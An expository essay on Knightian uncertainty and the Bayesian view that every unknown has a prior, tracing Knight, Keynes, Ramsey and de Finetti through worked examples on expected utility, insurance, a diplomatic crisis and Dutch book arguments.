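# Knightian Uncertainty and the Bayesian Claim That Every Unknown Has a Prior

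## Probabilities, priors and the question in dispute

Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty for which the evidence supports no single numerical probability. Economists and philosophers have argued for a century over whether it exists. In 1921, the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes both held that some unknowns have no measurable probability. Bayesians reply that every unknown can and should have one, if only as a measure of someone's belief. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, describe the Bayesian view as dominant in economic theory since the mid-twentieth century.

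Everyone in this dispute accepts that people often don't know what will happen, but they disagree about how a rational person should handle that ignorance. Following the disagreement takes a little decision theory (the study of how to choose without knowing the outcome) and one rule of probability.

### Acts, states and expected utility

Decision theorists usually write a choice down as a table. The rows are acts, the things the chooser can do. The columns are states, the ways the world might be that the chooser cannot control, and together they make up the state space. Each cell holds the outcome of that act in that state. In the example below, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. She gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good she thinks it is.

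| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, unencumbered: 10 | 4 |

The expected utility of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it has an expected utility of 5, because its value is 5 whatever the weather. The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, so she should take the umbrella.

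Utility differs from money, as Daniel Bernoulli showed in 1738 with a lottery ticket that has a 50% chance of paying 20,000 ducats and a 50% chance of paying nothing. A rich man may sensibly buy it for 9,000 ducats, since it returns 10,000 on average, but a pauper would be unwise to, because the ducats he would give up are worth far more to him than the further ones he might win. Most decision theorists now treat utility as a measure of preference between gambles as well as between sure things, so ranking the outcomes is not enough. If the walker keeps the same order but scores the outcomes 2, 4 and 8 (wet, encumbered, unencumbered), leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it.

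The choice can also depend on the probability of rain, *p*. With the utilities in the table, leaving the umbrella is worth 10 × (1 − *p*), which beats 5 only when *p* is below one half. A walker who knows only that *p* is between 0.55 and 0.9 should therefore take the umbrella. If she can say only that *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7, this rule doesn't settle the choice until she picks a number. Much of the dispute is about whether she has to pick one.

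She also has to decide how much to include in the state space. Statisticians tend to use a small one, such as the possible values of a few parameters that stay fixed while the data come in. Gilboa and Marinacci point out that economic theorists often use a "grand" state space, in which each state specifies everything that could ever matter, from the beginning of time. Each state then already includes past experience, so the chooser must assign probabilities to an enormous list of states before seeing any data. Gilboa and Marinacci think any particular assignment looks highly arbitrary.

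### Credences, priors and Bayes' rule

The walker could have taken her 0.6 from a weather forecast, but the arithmetic works just as well if it is only her own degree of confidence. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident that a train will be on time has a credence of 0.8 that it will. Philosophers often link credences to betting, so that a person with this credence should be willing to pay up to $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if the train is on time. The link is rough, since someone who hates gambling may refuse the ticket at any price. A person's credences across a complete list of mutually exclusive possibilities must add up to 1.

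A prior is the credences an agent holds before the evidence in question arrives. Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, connects the prior to the credences the agent should hold afterwards. For a hypothesis H and evidence E it reads

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

Suppose a player suspects that a die is loaded to land on six half the time, instead of one time in six. She thinks this unlikely and gives it a credence of 0.1, leaving 0.9 for a fair die. Then she rolls two sixes in a row. Before the rolls, her credence that the die was loaded *and* would give two sixes was 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025. Her credence that it was fair and would give two sixes was 0.9 × 1/36, which is also 0.025. The other 0.95 of her credence was in rolls that did not happen. Following the procedure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*,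 she sets her credence in everything the evidence excludes to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor until it sums to 1. The two remaining credences are equal, so her credence that the die is loaded rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

The updating is mechanical, but the result depends on her prior. A player with a prior of 0.5 would end at 0.9 after the same two sixes, and a player with a prior of 0.01 would end at about 0.08. This hardly matters with a die, because the players can keep rolling and their credences will converge. With an event that happens once, there may be no further trials to bring their credences together. Bayesians disagree about which priors are acceptable. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that is coherent, meaning roughly that it obeys the rules of probability. Objective Bayesians also want it to be free from bias, which for them means at least spreading credence evenly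 over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to.

### A die, a house fire and a first crisis

The six faces of a fair die are alike in every respect that affects how it falls, so each has a probability of 1/6, and anyone who accepts that the die is fair will give the same number. But Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, in *Probability and Uncertainty in Economic Modeling*, say that probabilities come ready-made only in very restricted settings such as state lotteries and casino games.

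Insurers cannot deduce the chance of a fire from the shape of a house, so they estimate it by counting past fires. The United States had 1.39 million fires in 2024, according to the National Fire Protection Association's *Fire Loss in the United States During 2024* (2026). Homeowners' claims for fire and lightning average $83,991, according to trade figures in PropertyCasualty360's *Strategies for a hassle free home insurance claim* (2024). Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 houses and an average of 250 burn each year (invented figures). The expected payout is then 0.0025 × $83,991, or about $210 a house, and the insurer can add its costs to set a premium. It can do this without knowing which houses will burn. If the fires are independent, the number of claims will fall between roughly 220 and 280 in nineteen years out of twenty.

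Plentiful records do not guarantee a single probability, even for heart disease, which is about as well documented as anything in medicine. Gilboa and Marinacci imagine a couple, John and Lisa, both 70-year-old smokers with the same cholesterol and blood pressure readings, and compare what five online calculators gave in May 2010 for their risk of developing heart disease within ten years. John's risk ranged from 25% to 53% and Lisa's from 11% to 27%, so an insurer would still have to choose a calculator.

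When two powerful agents, such as two states, face their first crisis with each other, we may want to know the probability that it ends in war. Neither has ever used its weapons against the other's, and their ways of reaching decisions, whether through a cabinet, a general staff or standing orders, have never interacted under pressure.

Symmetry gives no reason to treat war and peace as equally likely, as it does for the two faces of a coin. It is also unclear which past cases to count. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler discuss a milder version of the problem, in which Bob, a school-leaver thinking of joining the army, wants to know how likely a war is in the next few years. He could work out what fraction of past conflicts led to war, but most recorded conflicts have little to do with his situation and none are identical to it. A regression might identify the relevant features, but past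 conflicts influenced one another in ways nobody can untangle. The two states are worse placed than Bob, because both have untried weapons and untried decision procedures. Yet they know a good deal about each other, so simply assigning a probability of 50% looks wrong too. Gilboa and Marinacci think most real problems are like this, with too much information for an even split and too little to single out one number.

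The number can matter a great deal. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one of the two states assigns a utility of 0 to yielding, 10 to standing firm while the other side backs down, and −990 to war. If *p* is the probability that standing firm leads to war, standing firm is worth 10 × (1 − *p*) − 990 × *p* = 10 − 1,000*p*, which is better than yielding only if *p* is below 1%. An adviser who puts the probability at 0.5% and one who puts it at 2% will recommend opposite courses, and it is hard to see what record either could use to show that the other is wrong.

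### Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity

Risk is uncertainty whose probabilities someone can calculate or take from records, as with the die and, roughly, the house fire. Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty for which, according to its proponents, the evidence supports no single numerical probability, as in cases like the crisis. Decision theorists call unknown odds ambiguity. The term fits best when the possible outcomes are known but their odds are not, as when someone draws a ball from an urn containing red and black balls in an unknown proportion.

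Authors do not keep to these definitions. Gilboa and Marinacci remark that economists now use "ambiguity", "uncertainty" and "Knightian uncertainty" interchangeably. Ghirardato's *Defining Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* treats Knightian uncertainty and ambiguity as the same thing, present whenever some event lacks an obvious probability that everybody would agree to. Eichberger and Kelsey's *Ambiguity* (2007) defines it as incomplete information about how likely events are. Daniel Ellsberg, who gave "ambiguity" its technical use in 1961, meant a quality of a person's information that depends on its amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" (quoted in Machina and Siniscalchi's *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, 2013). These definitions can classify the same case differently. John's heart disease is ambiguous by Ghirardato's test because the calculators give different probabilities for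 it, yet many people would call it a textbook risk because the estimates rest on so many records.

### Three questions

Whether the crisis "has a probability" could mean any of three things, and people in this debate often talk past one another because they are answering different questions.

Whether a probability can be measured depends on whether there is a symmetry or a record that would lead informed people to roughly the same figure. The die has such a symmetry and the house fire has such a record, although the figure for the fire depends on which houses are counted. Few people would claim that the crisis has either. A Bayesian can agree, because her claim that every unknown has a prior does not depend on such evidence.

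The question of whether a coherent agent must act as if it had a prior concerns the pattern of the agent's choices, whatever the evidence behind them. The American statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions chooses as though maximizing expected utility with some set of personal probabilities. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler note that the result concerns a person's decisions and does not imply that the person does this calculation mentally. Whether a rational agent has to meet the conditions remains open.

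An agent who can assign a probability to an event might still do badly to rely on that number alone. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler describe an admissions officer, Ann, with two applicants. One comes from a college she knows well, and about 60% of the similar students she has seen went on to graduate. The other comes from a country she knows nothing about, so she uses the success rate of the whole programme, which is also 60%. An expected-utility maximizer who adopts both figures will value a bet on one applicant the same as a bet on the other. Ann may feel safer betting on the applicant she knows something about, and whether she is justified in acting on that feeling is a separate question from whether the two figures are right.

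A strict Bayesian will say that the probability of war in the crisis cannot be measured, but that a coherent government must still act as if it had one, and so should work out its credence and be guided by it. Gilboa and Marinacci agree that the probability cannot be measured but reject the rest. They hold that a country's leaders make no mistake if they decide on military action without forming Bayesian probabilities, and that admitting ignorance is more rational than pretending to know.

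One can also accept Savage's conditions and still distrust the number, since, as Gilboa and Marinacci note, a person may accept from the conditions that she ought to have a probability without learning which one. She might decide about the crisis by thinking hard about how bad a war would be, and regard the probability her choice implies as a by-product. One can even doubt the expected utility rule when the odds are perfectly well known. Gilboa (2014), in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, takes the Bayesian commitment to be that uncertainty should have probabilities, which decision theorists have then combined with expected utility. Machina and Siniscalchi describe agents who have a definite probability for every event but do not rank their gambles by expected utility. Such an agent would agree with the Bayesian on the chance of every face of the die and could still turn down a bet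 the Bayesian would take.

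## Knight and Keynes on uncertainty that cannot be measured

Knight's theory of uncertainty began as a theory of profit. In the economists' model of perfect competition, firms bid for labour and materials until these cost as much as the product sells for, which leaves no profit. Yet real firms constantly make profits and losses. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) explained that a firm agrees in advance what it will pay for labour and materials, but finds out only afterwards what the product will sell for. Profit therefore depends on people's ignorance of the future. If everyone could foresee the selling price, competition would remove the profit however fast conditions changed.

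Some kinds of ignorance don't produce profit either. A champagne maker can't tell which of his bottles will burst, but he knows roughly what share will, so he treats the loss as a fixed cost and adds it to the price. Building owners do the same with fire by paying insurance premiums. Knight concluded that any uncertainty people can deal with in this way is a cost of doing business. To explain profit, he needed a kind of uncertainty that pooling cases would not remove.

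### How alike the cases are

Knight distinguished three types of probability judgment, according to how alike the cases are that a person can put into one group.

A priori probability belongs to games of chance. The throws of a perfect die differ only in factors that really are indeterminate, so a mathematician can calculate the chance of a six. Knight thought it would be ridiculous to throw the die a few hundred thousand times to find out. If someone did, and sixes came up too often, nobody who knew the die was perfect would change the figure. He added that businesses practically never meet this type of probability.

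Statistical probability comes from counting cases, such as how many buildings burn. Buildings differ from one another much more than throws of a die do, so the rate describes the group and not any one building. Most people would say that a six "really" has a one-in-six chance, but nobody would confidently say that a particular house "really" has some definite chance of burning on a particular day. Actuaries bring the rate closer to the individual building by dividing groups more finely and adjusting for unusual buildings, but Knight saw a paradox in dividing until the members of a group are identical. If people were exactly alike and lived in exactly the same circumstances, then, assuming nature is uniform, they would all die at the same moment, and there would be no probability left to measure.

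Estimates are the third type, in which there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to make a large investment in extending his works. He calculates and measures what he can, then estimates how the extension will turn out. But he can't calculate the probability that this estimate is wrong, as he could with a die, and he can't look it up, because there are too few similar cases to tabulate. In the next chapter Knight called the measurable kind "risk", which covers both the die and the fire, and kept "uncertainty" for situations like the manufacturer's.

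The manufacturer still has a view about how good his estimate is. Knight argued that a person first forms an estimate and then judges its value, and that what he does depends as much on his confidence in the estimate as on how favourable it is. He was arguing against the economist Irving Fisher, who held that there is only one estimate, the feeling of probability itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that the manufacturer gives the extension a 0.8 chance of paying and is 0.7 confident in that figure. Knight described the degree of uncertainty a person feels as the product of the two, which here is 0.56. A Bayesian would also arrive at a single number, but she would add the chance that the extension pays even though the estimate was unsound. If she gives the extension a 0.5 chance of paying when the estimate is unsound, her total is 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71.

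### Two admissions

Knight wrote that the difference between statistical probabilities and estimates is "a matter of degree only", since no two buildings are quite alike and no decision is wholly unlike every other. He drew no sharp line between risk and uncertainty, though people often cite him for one. Someone could count how many past factory extensions succeeded, although Knight found it hard to imagine a manufacturer acting on the result. Someone could also group together all of one man's decisions, whatever they were about, and Knight thought people do this constantly when they choose whom to put in charge of a business.

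Insurance in Knight's day covered most of the range from measurable risk to unmeasurable uncertainty. Life insurers, who could sort people by age, sex, occupation and medical examination, could calculate probabilities almost as precisely as for a die. Fire insurers had thousands of classes of building and still needed a good deal of judgment. Underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, would insure businesses against the postponement of a coronation, or guarantee the weather in a place that kept no weather records. Knight called this "almost pure guesswork". But he noticed that competent, cautious underwriters collected enough in premiums to cover the losses on even the strangest policies, because their good and bad guesses tended to cancel out.

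That raises a difficulty for his theory of profit. If Lloyd's can insure a coronation, it is not obvious why nobody will insure the manufacturer against the failure of his extension. Knight answered that the result depends too much on the manufacturer himself. An outsider can't inspect or control his judgment, and a man whose losses fall on somebody else has less reason to be careful, which insurers call moral hazard. The manufacturer therefore has to bear the uncertainty himself, and his profit or loss is the result. He can reduce it only by making more such decisions, so that his mistakes offset one another, which Knight thought was one reason firms grow.

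Knight's other admission concerns an urn of red and black balls. One man knows only that the urn holds both colours, and another knows that there are three red balls for every black one. Knight considered whether the chance of red is one half for the first man, or really three quarters without his knowing it. Either way, if this man has to bet, he "would have to act on the supposition that the chances are equal". Knight still distinguished him from someone betting on a fair coin. With the coin, he said, we know positively that there is no reason for it to fall one way rather than the other, whereas the man at the urn merely knows of no reason to expect one colour over the other. Knight also imagined a man who may look into the urn but not count the balls, and who therefore has an estimate, which differs from both ignorance and an exact count. But Knight had conceded that all three men at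 the urn can bet, and that the ignorant man has a definite number to bet with.

Knight went further in the next chapter. When only a single case is at stake, he wrote, "there is no difference for conduct between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty". The person expresses his confidence as a fraction and feels about it as he would about any other odds. Knight then added that hardly anyone faces a case in complete isolation. A person with many ventures can expect measured risks to average out much more than unmeasured ones. The one exception he allowed was a decision on which someone's whole fortune or life depends. The crisis between two states in the previous section is a very clear case of Knightian uncertainty, but if war could destroy the state, its government faces this kind of isolated decision, and by Knight's own argument the distinction makes no difference to what it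 does.

### Three readings of Knight

These admissions help to explain why economists have disagreed about what Knight meant. Most of them learned that by risk Knight meant cases in which people can assign probabilities, and by uncertainty cases in which they can't. Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, point out that this reading made it easy to ignore him. Once economists had come to regard a probability as the chooser's own assessment, a person could assign one to anything, and the category of uncertainty was empty. The reading is also hard to reconcile with Knight's manufacturer, who does assign a probability, a fact that Knight said could hardly be overemphasized. But he denied that the manufacturer's figure measures anything outside the manufacturer's head.

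LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, therefore argued that the usual reading of Knight is wrong. They hold that he shared the modern view that people always act as if they had subjective probabilities. On their account, uncertainty means a situation in which the insurance market collapses because of moral hazard or adverse selection, where the people most likely to claim are the keenest to buy. Knight's remarks on the urn and on single cases fit this reading well, as does his explanation of why nobody insures the manufacturer.

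Langlois and Cosgel reply that insurance can fail without any Knightian uncertainty. In George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, which can wreck the market. But everyone in the model agrees that some cars are good and others bad, and on what makes a car bad. Langlois and Cosgel think Knight was interested in situations where people lack such agreed categories. On their reading, the manufacturer's first estimate may be an attempt to work out what could happen if he builds, rather than a probability. Only then can he judge how likely each possibility is. They conclude that it matters little whether his probabilities are subjective, because the difficulty came earlier, in listing the possibilities.

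Knight's wording supports Langlois and Cosgel on the order of explanation. He described the typical business risk as "uninsurable (because unmeasurable and this because unclassifiable)", so the failure of insurance is a result of uncertainty and can't be its definition. But they stretch his idea of classification. When Knight said that there was no basis for classifying instances, he mostly meant that the manufacturer can't find a group of similar extensions to compare with his own. This is different from being unable to list the ways his extension might turn out, since he may know that it will either pay or not and still have no comparable cases from which to get the odds. Knight mentioned in passing events so revolutionary that nobody could have expected them, but he did not base his definition of uncertainty on them.

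All three readings support the fairly modest claim that people facing Knightian uncertainty have degrees of confidence and act on them, but have no group of similar cases that would show whether those degrees are right.

### Probability as a relation to evidence

Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) in the same year, and his disagreement with Knight starts with what a probability is. Keynes took it to be a logical relation between a body of evidence and a conclusion. Evidence can prove or disprove a conclusion, but often it supports the conclusion only partially. The probability is the degree of that support, and so also the degree of belief that the evidence makes rational. Keynes wrote the probability of a conclusion *a* given evidence *h* as *a/h*.

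Keynes compared probability to distance. A place can be three miles away only from somewhere, and a statement can be probable only relative to some evidence. New evidence gives a conclusion a new probability, but it doesn't make the old one a mistake, because that was relative to the old evidence. Nor does the probability depend on anybody's opinion. Two people with the same evidence who give a conclusion different probabilities can't both be right. Keynes thought that people recognize these relations between evidence and conclusion by something like direct logical insight. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey set out to refute this theory in *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926.

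Knight's manufacturer can always express his confidence as a fraction, but Keynes held that a probability has a numerical value only where the possibilities can be divided into alternatives that the evidence supports equally, as with the faces of a die. A traditional rule, which Keynes named the principle of indifference, was supposed to supply such alternatives everywhere. It says that if we know of no reason to favour one possibility over another, we should treat them as equally probable. Keynes showed that, without restrictions, the principle leads to contradictions. Suppose we know only that a substance's specific volume (the space that a given mass of it takes up) lies between 1 and 3. The principle makes it as likely to lie between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 3. But density is one divided by specific volume, so the density lies between 1/3 and 1, and the principle makes it as likely to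 be above 2/3 as below. This means the specific volume is as likely to lie between 1 and 1.5 as between 1.5 and 3. The two results can't both be right, yet they follow from the same information.

### Probabilities without numbers

Probabilities that have no numerical value can sometimes still be ranked. A generalization that has passed three varied experiments is more probable than it was after two, but Keynes could find no principle for saying how much more. If a thunderstorm breaks out during a walk, the walker becomes less likely to get home alive, again by no definite amount. Someone with statistics on deaths by lightning could perhaps calculate a figure, but it would be a probability based on different evidence, so it would not give the walker's probability a number.

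In other cases Keynes thought probabilities could not even be ranked. He imagined three sets of experiments, each supporting a different generalization. One set is larger, another varies the conditions more carefully, and the third supports a bolder generalization. He saw no way to say which generalization is most probable. He also gave an everyday example in which the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Rain may then be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor exactly as likely, and a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella may as well follow a whim rather than spend time debating it.

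This sounds paradoxical only if we assume that all probabilities lie on one line. Keynes compared probability to similarity. A book bound in blue morocco (goatskin) is more like one in red morocco than a book in blue calf is. But it is hard to say whether the blue morocco or a red calf binding is more like the red morocco, since one matches it in leather and the other in colour. Keynes pictured probabilities as points on many paths that all run from impossibility to certainty. If two probabilities lie on the same path, the one nearer certainty is greater. If no path connects them, neither is greater and they are not equal. The numerical probabilities all lie on one path, and some probabilities off that path can still be greater or less than one on it.

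A probability without a number can still have numerical limits. Keynes thought people went wrong when they judged that a probability lay between two numerical ones and concluded that it must have an exact value too. An adviser might reasonably say that the chance of war in a crisis is between one in a thousand and one in ten. On Keynes's view, it does not follow that the chance is a particular number that she has failed to find.

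Lloyd's underwriters would quote a figure for practically anything, which is an obvious objection to the claim that some probabilities cannot be measured. Keynes replied that an underwriter needs only a premium higher than the probability, and he can set one without knowing the probability itself. Often he does not need even that. In August 1912, Lloyd's was quoting 60 per cent for a policy that paid out if Woodrow Wilson won the American presidential election, 30 per cent for William Taft and 20 per cent for Theodore Roosevelt. These add up to 110, so a broker who sold equal amounts of all three would make 10 per cent whichever of them won. The rates also moved with demand for each policy, even without new information about the election. The argument works well against reading probabilities straight off market prices. It is weaker against asking the underwriter which bets he would take on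 either side, since he might then have to reveal something closer to an opinion.

Keynes found that courts also produced numbers by ignoring some of the evidence. In a beauty contest run by a newspaper, readers chose 50 finalists from 6,000 photographs, and an actor-manager, Seymour Hicks, was to give prizes to 12 of them. One finalist missed the selection because the organizers had not given her a fair opportunity to attend, and she sued for the lost chance of a prize. An appeal judge put the average finalist's chance at about one in four. But she had come first in her district, which made her chance better than some of the others', and the result depended on Hicks's taste. Nobody could say how much either fact should change the figure, so the judge left them out. Keynes accepted the figure as rough justice, but not as a measurement of her chance.

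### Weight of evidence

Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from what he called the weight of the argument. Probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while weight depends on the total amount of both. Relevant new evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always increases the weight.

Keynes's example again uses urns. One holds black and white balls in equal numbers. In the other the proportion is unknown, and each ball is as likely to be black as white. Ellsberg made a similar pair of urns famous in 1961. The probability of drawing white is one half in both cases, but the argument for it has more weight where we know the proportion. Knight's ignorant bettor is like someone facing the second urn. Knight said that he must act as if the chances were equal. Keynes, who thought a probability was relative to evidence, could say that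 for this man they *are* equal, though the figure rests on very little evidence.

Keynes distinguished weight from the probability that a probability is correct. If the evidence makes a conclusion 50% probable, that remains true however little evidence there is. Weight also differs from precision. Suppose a quantity must be a whole number from 5 to 9, and 5 is by far the most probable. If new evidence ruled out 6 and 7 and made 8 and 9 more probable, we would know more but have a less precise estimate.

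Keynes left open whether weight should affect decisions. He thought it plausible that it should, but he struggled to think of a clear example and was not sure that the idea had much practical significance. The natural advice is to gather more evidence before acting, but at some point gathering more is no longer worth the trouble, and he could find no principle for deciding when.

### "We simply do not know"

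Sixteen years later Keynes returned to the subject as an economist defending his theory of employment against its critics. Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, complained that economists treated the future as if its risks were open to exact actuarial calculation. By "uncertain" he meant something stronger than "not certain." Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy only slightly, and the weather moderately. His examples of real uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest in twenty years' time, the date at which a new invention would become obsolete, and the position of wealthy people in the society of 1970. For these, he wrote, there is no scientific basis for any calculable probability: "We simply do not know."

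In his next sentence, which people often leave out when quoting him, Keynes said that because we have to act, we do our best to overlook this awkward fact and behave as if we had added up all the prospective advantages and disadvantages, each multiplied by its probability. That is the expected-utility calculation from the previous section, and Keynes thought people only pretend to make it, to save their faces as rational beings. In his view, they actually follow conventions. They assume that the future will be more like the present than past experience justifies, and that existing prices reflect future prospects correctly. Since they don't trust their own judgment, they also copy everyone else's.

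Keynes thought this had consequences an economist could observe. Opinions based on so little evidence can collapse without warning, and investment collapses with them. When people distrust their conventions, they want to hold money, which earns nothing, and borrowers have to offer more interest to persuade them to lend it. If everyone had well-founded probabilities, he argued, hardly anyone outside a lunatic asylum would want to use money as a store of wealth. Later economists have found other reasons for holding cash, so its popularity by itself is not strong evidence that people lack such probabilities. Sudden swings in opinion are better evidence, although a Bayesian can reply that we should expect people with weak evidence to change their minds easily.

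Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, reports that most Keynes scholars now see the 1937 article as a continuation of the *Treatise*. The two fit together reasonably well, since Keynes said in 1937 only that the evidence gives no calculable probability of war, not that it has no bearing on whether there will be one. Dow also contrasts Keynes, for whom uncertainty comes in degrees, with Knight, who in Dow's account sorted everything into two categories. That reading of Knight is hard to reconcile with his remark that the difference is only one of degree.

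### Where they part

Both men would expect the two governments in the crisis to act without a record of similar cases or a symmetry among outcomes that could give them a probability of war. They would disagree about what a minister has in mind when he acts. Knight thinks the minister has a degree of confidence that he can always write as a fraction, but no group of similar crises to check it against, so others can at best ask how good his judgment has been in the past. Keynes thinks there may be no fraction that the evidence justifies, and perhaps no answer even to whether war is more likely than drawing an ace from a pack of cards. Keynes was the more radical of the two in this respect, although he is often remembered only for the 1937 article, in which he sounds much like Knight.

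Keynes also held that two ministers with the same evidence and different opinions can't both be rational, because there is a fact about what the evidence supports, even if that support can't be expressed as a number. Knight offered no such standard. He thought judgment was largely unconscious and beyond analysis, and said only that people must be fairly good at it or they could not live in the world at all.

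Neither Knight nor Keynes claimed that people without measurable probabilities have no beliefs about the future, that they cannot make decisions, or that their choices would look irrational to an observer who assumed they were maximizing expected utility. If the two governments behave exactly as if each had worked out the chance of war, that is not evidence against Knight or Keynes. Knight's manufacturer does much the same, and Keynes said that practical people would do their best to act that way.

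## The argument that a coherent agent always has probabilities

In *Truth and Probability*, Frank Ramsey agreed with Keynes that a probability can be a degree of belief, but he said he couldn't perceive the logical relations that Keynes thought made one degree of belief correct. He suspected that nobody else could either, because people agree so little about which relation holds between any two statements.

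It seemed to Ramsey that people agree about probabilities in the wrong cases. Everyone gives a coin a probability of one half of landing heads, though nobody can say exactly what evidence that probability is based on. Yet no one claims to know the probability of "this is red" given "that is blue", though both statements are as simple as they could be. Ramsey said it was as if everyone knew the laws of geometry but no one could tell whether a given object was round or square.

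Suppes remarks in *Ramsey's psychological theory of belief* that the objection is psychological, and one man's failure to perceive something is usually weak evidence that it isn't there. Keynes had allowed that some people have more logical intuition than others, but Gillies points out in *The subjective theory* that he could hardly have used that reply against Ramsey, who was a brilliant logician. The argument from disagreement is better because it doesn't depend on who is making it. If two advisers study the same crisis and one puts the chance of war at 0.5% and the other at 2%, Keynes has to say that at least one has misjudged the evidence, and he offers no way of finding out which.

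### Belief as readiness to act

Ramsey then needed another account of what a degree of belief is. He concluded that it is, roughly, how far we are prepared to act on the belief. He rejected the view that it is the strength of a feeling, because people feel almost nothing about the things they take for granted. Gillies gives the example of cutting a slice of bread. He is quite sure that it will nourish him and not poison him, but he has no feeling about it. The old way to measure how far a person will act on a belief is to offer her bets and see what odds she will accept. Ramsey thought this method basically sound, because "all our lives we are in a sense betting." Someone who walks to the station, for example, is betting that a train will run.

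Money is an awkward unit for these bets. Large sums distort the odds for the reason Bernoulli gave, and people can't be bothered with tiny ones. Ramsey therefore measured the stakes by how much the person wants the outcomes. He looked for a statement whose truth she doesn't care about for its own sake and which she believes to degree one half. He could recognize one because she would not mind which way round he attached two unequal prizes to its being true and its being false. With such a statement he could offer her even gambles, compare the gaps between prizes, and so build a scale of value. Once he had the scale, a single case of indifference would give a credence. If she would as soon have X for certain as a gamble that gives Y when a statement is true and Z when it is false, her credence in the statement is

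(X − Z) / (Y − Z).

The government in the crisis valued yielding at 0, the other side's retreat at 10 and war at −990. If it is indifferent between yielding and standing firm, its credence that the other side will back down is (0 + 990) / (10 + 990), or 0.99. That leaves a 1% chance of war, which is the threshold from the earlier calculation. Ramsey's method reverses that calculation by inferring the credence from the choice.

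Gillies doubts that anyone could carry this out. He sees no satisfactory way to compare an hour's swimming with an hour's reading, and he thinks that getting a person to rank all possible courses of the world, as Ramsey proposed, is pure fantasy. He prefers bets of modest sums, like those the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used with his students. De Finetti had them quote odds on Italian football matches and invited the porter to join in. The porter nearly always did best, because he knew the most about football.

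### Bets that lose whatever happens

De Finetti developed the same theory independently of Ramsey. He had worked it out by April 1928 and began publishing it in 1930, a year before Ramsey's paper appeared posthumously. De Finetti's fullest early account dates from 1937.

In de Finetti's version, a person names a number *q*, her betting quotient, for an event. An opponent then chooses a stake *S*. She pays *qS* and receives *S* if the event happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives her net gain as *S* − *qS* if it happens and −*qS* if it doesn't. The opponent may also choose a negative stake, which makes her the seller of the bet. She has to name *q* before she knows which side she will be on, so she has no reason to set it below her real opinion, as she would if she knew she was buying, or above it, as she would if she knew she was selling.

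A person's betting quotients are coherent if no opponent can choose stakes that make them lose whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees such a loss is called a Dutch book. Suppose a bettor's quotients for the 1912 election are the Lloyd's rates, 0.6 for Wilson, 0.3 for Taft and 0.2 for Roosevelt. An opponent sells them a $100 ticket on each candidate for a total of $110. Only one candidate can win, so the bettor gets back at most $100. Now suppose their quotients are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.15, and one of the three is certain to win. The opponent buys all three tickets from them for $90, and the bettor has to pay out $100. They can avoid both losses only if their quotients add up to 1.

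The general proof is nearly as short. Take any list of events of which exactly one must happen, and put the same stake *S* on each. Whichever event happens, the opponent's gain is

*S* × (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₙ − 1).

If the quotients add up to more than 1, the opponent is certain to win with a positive stake, and if they add up to less, with a negative one. De Finetti also proved the converse. If the quotients add up to 1, the opponent's average gain, weighted by the person's own quotients, is zero whatever stakes he chooses, so he can't gain in every case.

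Bayes' rule relies on the rule that the probability of two events both happening is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. The argument for this rule uses conditional bets, which the bookmaker calls off and refunds if some condition fails. Suppose a minister gives a probability of 0.4 to a rival's mobilizing, 0.5 to war if the rival mobilizes, and 0.3 to mobilization followed by war. The last figure should be 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. At the minister's prices, an opponent can sell him a $100 ticket on mobilization and war for $30, then buy from him a $100 ticket on war, conditional on mobilization, for $50 and a $50 ticket on mobilization for $20. The minister is $40 ahead at first, but he loses $10 overall in every case. If the rival doesn't mobilize, he refunds the $50 for the conditional ticket. If the rival mobilizes without a war, he pays $50 on the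 mobilization ticket. If war follows, he pays the same $50, and his $100 winnings cover the $100 he owes on the conditional ticket. The minister quotes all these prices today, so a further argument is needed to show that he should raise his probability of war to 0.5 once the rival has mobilized.

Nobody actually offers ministers such bets, so the argument can't rest only on the threat of losing money. Ramsey treated the sure loss as a symptom of inconsistency. The man with the 1912 quotients values three tickets at a total of $110 when he considers them one by one, though he knows that together they can never pay more than $100.

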